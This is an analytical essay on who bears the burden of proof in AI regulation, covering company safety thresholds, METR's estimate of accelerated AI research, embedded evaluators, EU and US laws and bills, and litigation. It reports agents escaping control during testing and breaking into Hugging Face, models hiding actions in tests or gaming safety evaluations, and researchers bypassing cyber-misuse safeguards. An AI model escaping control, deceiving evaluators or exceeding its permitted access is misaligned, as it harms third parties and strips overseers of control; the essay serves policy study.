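In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold for these safeguards concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. It said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans of those using the model scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of those who had only the internet. The company called the safeguards precautionary and provisional, keeping the option of removing them if better evidence arrived.

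OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this but had chosen to be cautious. The practical result was much the same as at Anthropic, but outsiders are less able to predict what a company will do next time when it describes its caution as a choice.

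Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, which Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company told prospective investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

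Letting a forecast trigger the threshold brings safeguards into force earlier, which is valuable if the danger could arrive between two tests. It also gives the company more discretion, because outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on. Cotra thought observed progress had already crossed the threshold, so she and Anthropic agreed on the result but not on the reasons for it.

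In all three cases the company announced that safeguards or a threshold applied. Outsiders have more to worry about when a company decides that a threshold does not apply, because it may then have nothing to announce. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in a private version of the report that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning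 threshold.

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But the company left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which is what a reader would most want to know. An outsider can reasonably trust the next such summary a little less.

### Acceleration at Anthropic and at Google

After 11 weeks of work between August and October 2026, METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the evidence, which included scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR also saw internal measurements from both main stages of training. Its staff did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

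The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate changes a good deal with the method of analysis.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
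| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so someone with only the published benchmarks cannot tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look bigger. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. A doubling on METR's measure is therefore not necessarily a doubling on Anthropic's.

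METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that AI had made it worthwhile to try ideas that used to take a day or two each to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

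Cotra worked out how much more researchers would have to produce to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both experiments and people's work. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the researchers' output must rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. She raised this to roughly ten because the easy discoveries would run out sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast.

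The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's figure assumes the doubling and so cannot confirm it, and METR considered the polls very loose evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

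Most of the evidence that METR found most informative remains secret. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can infer little from this secrecy, since a company would hide a method for faster research whether it worked twice or three times as well as the old one. They also have METR's conclusions, which it was free to publish, but they can't see much of the evidence behind them. Brinsa reports that METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

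Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who had written the *AI 2027* scenario or worked with its team, relied heavily on METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Before the report, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Afterward, all of them expected this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They wrote "if they're right" about METR's estimate, and their readers have to trust both METR and the forecasters.

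Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October the company found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Google attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

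The 88% figure is weak evidence against acceleration, because a programmer who steers every change may still make five times as many changes in a day. The steady index is better evidence, but it is Google's own, and failing to detect a speed-up does not rule one out. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have meant something compatible with the October report, for example that AI made up for growing difficulties elsewhere, but an outsider who has only the two statements cannot tell.

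The companies' incentives don't settle whether their research has sped up. Google avoids awkward questions about safeguards by reporting no speed-up. Anthropic invited those questions by admitting one, which makes its account more believable, but it was also preparing to sell shares to investors who might welcome the news. METR has no shares to sell, so its estimate is better evidence about Anthropic than either company's account of itself. The estimate is weak evidence about Google, which has different models and may use them differently. It is reasonable to conclude that research at Anthropic has probably sped up a good deal, and that nobody outside Google knows whether the same is true there.

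### Cotra's case for producing evidence first

In September 2026, before METR published that estimate, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was too soon to discuss how to verify AI companies' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on tests of good behaviour only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. In her view, no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence about the risk.

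In legal terms, Cotra is asking developers to meet a burden of production, which means presenting evidence before anyone argues about whether it is persuasive. In a safety case, the developer starts with a claim and gathers evidence to support it, whereas Cotra would prefer investigators to start with a question and look for evidence either way.

She expects publication to help in several ways. Companies could copy safety methods that work, which is hard now because competitors rarely share details in private, for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would probably accept more delay for safety, since they stand to lose from a disaster but gain much less from speed than companies do. Readers could also judge the evaluators' work. If a company hires a friendly evaluator who reports only that everything is fine, nobody can tell whether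 the investigation was any good.

Cotra works at METR and would presumably like to see more investigations like its own, but her proposal would also expose METR to more criticism. She admits that full transparency is impossible. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

The hardest objection to publishing the evidence is that some of it is dangerous. If Anthropic's redacted material shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it might make every developer faster, but Cotra wants the industry to be able to slow down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder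 to check.

These reasons deserve different weight. Nobody should publish instructions for getting a model to design a virus. Information that would help rivals is a harder case, because the public's interest in a slower race and the company's interest in winning it both favour secrecy, and an outsider cannot tell which one was the reason for a particular redaction. Some evidence could surely be published without enabling misuse or helping rivals. For example, Anthropic did not need to reveal any method to say in August that its estimate was close to two.

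### Evaluators inside the companies

Courts sometimes handle trade secrets by letting a judge or the other side's experts see documents withheld from the public. AI companies began a voluntary version of this in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside groups that would work within the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

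| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review of Anthropic's August report | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
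| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's terms of access have improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms. Anthropic made no redactions to the review, but readers had to trust the company's restraint. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and a workspace. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, as do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

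OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

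Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank examiner can check reserves against a legal minimum and call on a government that can punish the bank. METR has no agreed minimum to apply. Anthropic gave it access voluntarily and could refuse individual requests during the acceleration study. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

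Even without such powers, evaluators can help outsiders draw better inferences. METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depend on them, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. If Apollo reported that OpenAI had refused to show it the records of one training run, outsiders would know that the records existed and who had withheld them. They could then ask OpenAI for a reason, and if it had none, they would have more reason to suspect that the records were unfavorable.

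## How laws and bills assign the burden

METR and Apollo Research can report what they find inside a developer, but neither can order it to stop. A legislature can give an official that power and decide how much the official must show before using it. As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law written for dangerous AI models, though several bills are pending in Congress. California has such a law, and the European Union (EU) has two relevant laws. These laws are too new to have much of a record, but legislatures have been making similar choices in drug and chemical laws for decades.

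### Drugs and chemicals

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 Americans died. The company had not tested the solvent's safety, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set time, the company could sell the drug. Since 1962 companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval and also show in well-controlled trials that the drug works.

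The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had approved on safety alone. By 1984 it had reviewed more than 3,000 products and found nearly a third of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for years because nobody had been required to show that they worked. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half since the law passed. His critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries as well, so the law may have caused only part of the fall.

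For chemicals already in use, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 62,000 of these chemicals stayed on the market. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but usually only after showing that it might be dangerous, which was hard to do without tests. In nearly three decades, it required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. The small number of restrictions was weak evidence that the other chemicals were safe, because hardly anyone had checked. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw most of it out because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome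 measures. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply data about its hazards, with more data for larger quantities. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. That year, the EU's chemicals agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it checked, though it tended to check suspicious ones.

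REACH registration does not mean that a chemical is safe. For most substances, authorities that want a restriction still have to show an unacceptable risk. REACH therefore gave companies the burden of production and left most of the burden of persuasion with the authorities, which is close to what Cotra wants for AI. The disappointing registrations suggest that someone also has to check what companies submit.

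### The EU's presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". A model belongs in the stricter group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Proving this for every model would be slow, so under Article 51 the Commission presumes it is true of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that number in about a month.

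The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52, it can argue at the same time that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and if they do not persuade the Commission, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the stricter rules apply to the provider while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must then give its own reasons, such as the number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new grounds.

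EU legislators in effect wrote a weak form of the scaling hypothesis into law. They assumed that a model trained with this much computing power is probably among the most capable, and left the provider to show otherwise. That assumption becomes less accurate over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A new model trained with that much computing power would still fall under the presumption in 2026, although it would be nowhere near the most advanced. Its provider would have a good case that the model lacks the capability the Commission presumes, but the provider has to disprove risk, and a mediocre model can still be risky if enough people use it.

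A mistaken classification does limited damage, however, because the provider does not need permission to release its model. It must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold formula therefore supports acting on fairly weak evidence. The computing power used in training is also at least easy to measure. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The Commission's proposal for that amendment did not change Articles 51 and 52.

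### Presumptions for people whom a product has harmed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Suppose an AI system that runs a family's heating switches it off during a frost, and the pipes burst. If the family sues the manufacturer, it doesn't have to prove carelessness, but it must prove that the product was defective, that it suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Because the family has no access to the software, the directive provides several presumptions in its favour.

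If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, much the same inference as the one drawn against the goldsmith in *Armory v Delamirie*. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

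Another presumption applies if the claimant would still face excessive difficulty proving her case because the technology is so complex. She then needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The new rule lowers the standard of proof a good deal in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced, but helps less in Ireland, where judges in civil cases already ask only whether a claim is more likely than not.

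The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The defence may matter a great deal for neural networks, whose faults even their developers often fail to find. The directive excludes property used purely for business. It also protects only individuals, so Hugging Face, a company, could not have relied on it after OpenAI's agents broke in.

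### What California already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break these rules.

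SB 53 does not require a developer to show that its model is safe, and it gives no official the power to stop a release. To win a penalty, the state would have to show that the developer failed to publish something, misled the public or broke its own framework. A developer can make a penalty less likely by promising little in its framework. If the framework promises only a ten-task test of hacking ability, the developer keeps its promise by running that test, even though such a test misses the ability more than half the time.

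American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws enacted by New York and Illinois. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that California's government recommended in November 2026 that the state set minimum standards itself. Minimum standards would stop developers from choosing an easy test, if the state could write good ones.

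### The order that stopped Claude Fable 5

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block releases that pose a catastrophic risk, as Quartz (2026) reported. Two days later the government in effect blocked two of Anthropic's models, although no such law was in place.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign person used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

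Officials were reacting to reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards against using the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. The department did not publish its letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

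In the letter, the department relied partly on a rule about the "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence services will obtain an item. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person in the world. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order set aside. On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

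A licence requirement puts the burden on the applicant, because the activity is forbidden until an official allows it. Anthropic bore that burden with no published standard to meet. The government did not have to convince a judge, or anyone else outside the government, before the order took effect. If the weakness was as serious as officials feared, acting fast may have prevented irreversible harm. If Anthropic was right, its customers lost two useful models for more than two weeks over a minor fault. Outsiders can't tell which side was right, because neither has published enough of its evidence.

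Policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies slow down new models. This is Kaplow's chilling effect. Secrecy makes it worse because developers that don't know the standard may hold back harmless models as well, instead of only those that would fail it.

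### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside evaluator with access to their unpublished records.

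The evaluator would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill thus describes the threshold probability in words but does not put a number on it, so two honest evaluators could reach different verdicts from the same tests. Evaluators would have to show that they are independent of the industry to get a licence. Someone injured by a model could win against a licensed evaluator only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, the middle standard that the Supreme Court chose in *Addington*.

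The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. "Imminent" means present or impending. The Secretary would therefore have to establish that there is a risk, not that a disaster will happen. A 5% chance of such an incident might be enough if it counts as "material", a word the bill does not define.

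The Secretary could issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that takes effect when the developer receives it. Normally the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger were too imminent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order".

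That burden is lighter than it sounds, because the Secretary would also decide whether it had been met, either personally or after a hearing before an officer of the Secretary's choosing. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. To continue it, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons, which would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge the evidence in court only after a final order, and the judge could overturn the order only if it was "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge asks whether the official considered the evidence and explained the decision sensibly, so an order can survive even if the judge would have decided the other way.

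One mistaken finding could keep a model out of use for up to 135 days. But the order would end if the Secretary did nothing, so the default would keep returning to the developer's favor. The expiry dates give developers some of the protection that a higher standard of proof would otherwise have to provide.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This might not have prevented the Fable 5 order, since the Commerce Department could have cited foreign espionage instead.

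### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a different bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and could not do so by its own order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have to establish a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

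Under Anthropic's draft bill, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Suppose a new model hides some of its actions during tests, and experts disagree about whether it could escape. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order would stand if the Secretary had given a sensible explanation of why the pessimists seemed right. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to weigh the experts' arguments afresh, and the department would lose if both sides seemed equally convincing. The model would stay available until the judge ordered otherwise.

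The word "imminent" makes the department's task even harder. A developer might be about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but building it might take that person a year. The attack would not be imminent before the release, and by the time it was, nobody could recall the weights. A judge might read the word broadly enough to cover this case, but the department could not count on it. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, although a judge reviewing an order under that bill would probably defer more to the Secretary's reading of the facts.

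Critics objected that the draft placed too heavy a burden on the department. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft required the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. In the threshold formula, the judge could therefore count the harm from a miss as zero, which would raise the threshold to 100%. A judge would be unlikely to ignore the danger, since the petition would be about it, but Calvin is right that the wording is lopsided.

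The department would also have little evidence of its own. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An official relying on such an audit would have trouble convincing a judge.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered the critics a few days later. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, so "it makes sense for courts to apply a meaningful standard". He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. But he added that the standard must not be so high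 that the government never uses the power when it needs to.

Mowshowitz thinks the comparison fails because workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with an advanced model might be permanent. He notes that even in workplace cases, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wants officials to be able to take a model down before arguing about it. He thinks the Fable 5 order showed that the government already works this way, but that it acted in "a terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal procedure with a quick challenge in court.

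Anthropic had more reason than most companies to fear abuse of such a power, having just lost two models to an unexplained letter. That experience strongly supports a prompt hearing before an independent judge, but it gives much less support to leaving a suspect model in use until the hearing ends, because a short suspension is usually easier to undo than an escape. Cimino also wrote that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers, although Stanciuc reports that it would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, the department could still bypass the judge by sending another letter like the one about Fable 5.

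Cimino promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that would override state laws. He wrote that it was probably time to re-evaluate the figures, taken from California law, for how much harm would justify blocking a model. He offered only to continue the discussion about the burden of proof.

### The SAFE AI outline and the December bills

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties, freedom for states to adopt stricter rules, and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system is widely used. That would give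 developers a burden of production, while the emergency power presumably requires the government to establish the danger. The announcement does not specify how sure the government would have to be or who would review its decision.

By 4 December the three representatives had turned the outline into a discussion draft, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that both bills would now leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much of SB 53. Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act goes further than either bill by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, as drug companies need approval before selling a drug. An official who was unsure about a model would not approve it, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft the model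 would usually stay on sale.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on an existing general state law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The state will normally have to convince the court that OpenAI more likely than not broke some other law, acted unfairly or did something likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

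*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Foreseeability matters because it is hard to call a company's safeguards unreasonable if nobody could have known they were too weak. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact events, so OpenAI did not need to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The state's case will be stronger if it can show that OpenAI knew its agents might break out of a test and attack someone.

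The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents are good evidence that OpenAI should have expected more of them if many came before July, but much weaker evidence if most came afterwards. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages. If a court agreed, it might hold the missing evidence against the company.

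OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This reply could help OpenAI, because a company that takes the same care as its competitors looks less careless. But OpenAI should have known about a problem that every lab faces, and a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

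The judge in the California suit can study an actual break-in, with logs, witnesses and a victim, while a regulator deciding whether to approve a model before release has to guess what it will do. But knowing how things turned out makes it harder to judge what people could have expected. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for protection against a flood, and most thought the flood too unlikely to justify it. Other participants were told that the city had not paid and the flood had happened, and most found the city negligent.

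The two approaches also differ in who loses out when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer that does not need approval can go ahead, and if the evidence after an accident is evenly balanced, the victims get nothing. When approval is required, a model stays off the market while its safety is in doubt, and the people it would have benefited lose out. A government can use both approaches. American drug companies need the FDA's approval, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court held that a patient could still sue a drug company over an inadequate warning, even though the FDA had approved it.

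A law could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face only if it covered models that developers were still testing, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency power does.

| Law, bill or case | Who must show what | To whom and to what standard | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The maker: the drug is safe and works | The FDA, with well-controlled trials | The drug stays off the market |
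| US chemicals law, 1976 to 2016 | The EPA: an unreasonable risk | The courts, with substantial evidence | The chemical stays on sale |
| REACH | The company: hazard data; authorities: an unacceptable risk if they want a restriction | The EU's chemicals agency for data; the European Commission for restrictions | No sale without data, then sale until a restriction |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | The provider: no systemic risk | The European Commission, with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments | The provider may release the model but has extra duties |
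| EU Product Liability Directive | The injured person: defect, damage and cause, with help from presumptions | A national court; "likely" is enough in very complex cases | The product stays on sale |
| SB 53 | The developer: its framework and risk assessments; the state: a breach | The public for reports; a court for penalties | The developer may release the model |
| Fable 5 order | The developer: grounds for a licence | The Commerce Department, with no published standard | Anthropic switched the models off |
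| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce: an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary, with "adequate evidence"; later a court that defers to the Secretary | The order stops the model for up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department: a foreseeable and imminent risk | A federal court, without deference | The model stays available until the court blocks it |
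| SAFE AI outline | The government: a serious and immediate danger | No standard announced | The model stays available until an emergency order |
| California's suit | The state: unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices | A state court; more likely than not | OpenAI carries on unless the court orders otherwise |

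## Comparing the allocations when probabilities cannot be agreed

A legislature can't use the threshold formula to choose among these ways of assigning the burden, because its members and their advisers disagree about how likely AI is to become dangerous. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%.

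Analysts call it deep uncertainty when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the possible results. Arguments about AI often involve all three. Two officials may disagree about whether METR's time horizon or Naam's in-house figures are the better guide to real work, how likely a dangerous model is, and how long they would delay a useful medicine for a safer release.

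### Whether to use probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. Insurers can use past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics linking the size of impacts to their frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

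Forecasters' judgements varied widely in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record on other questions would not show whose probability estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. She would rate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times too high. Yet the other forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring her under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

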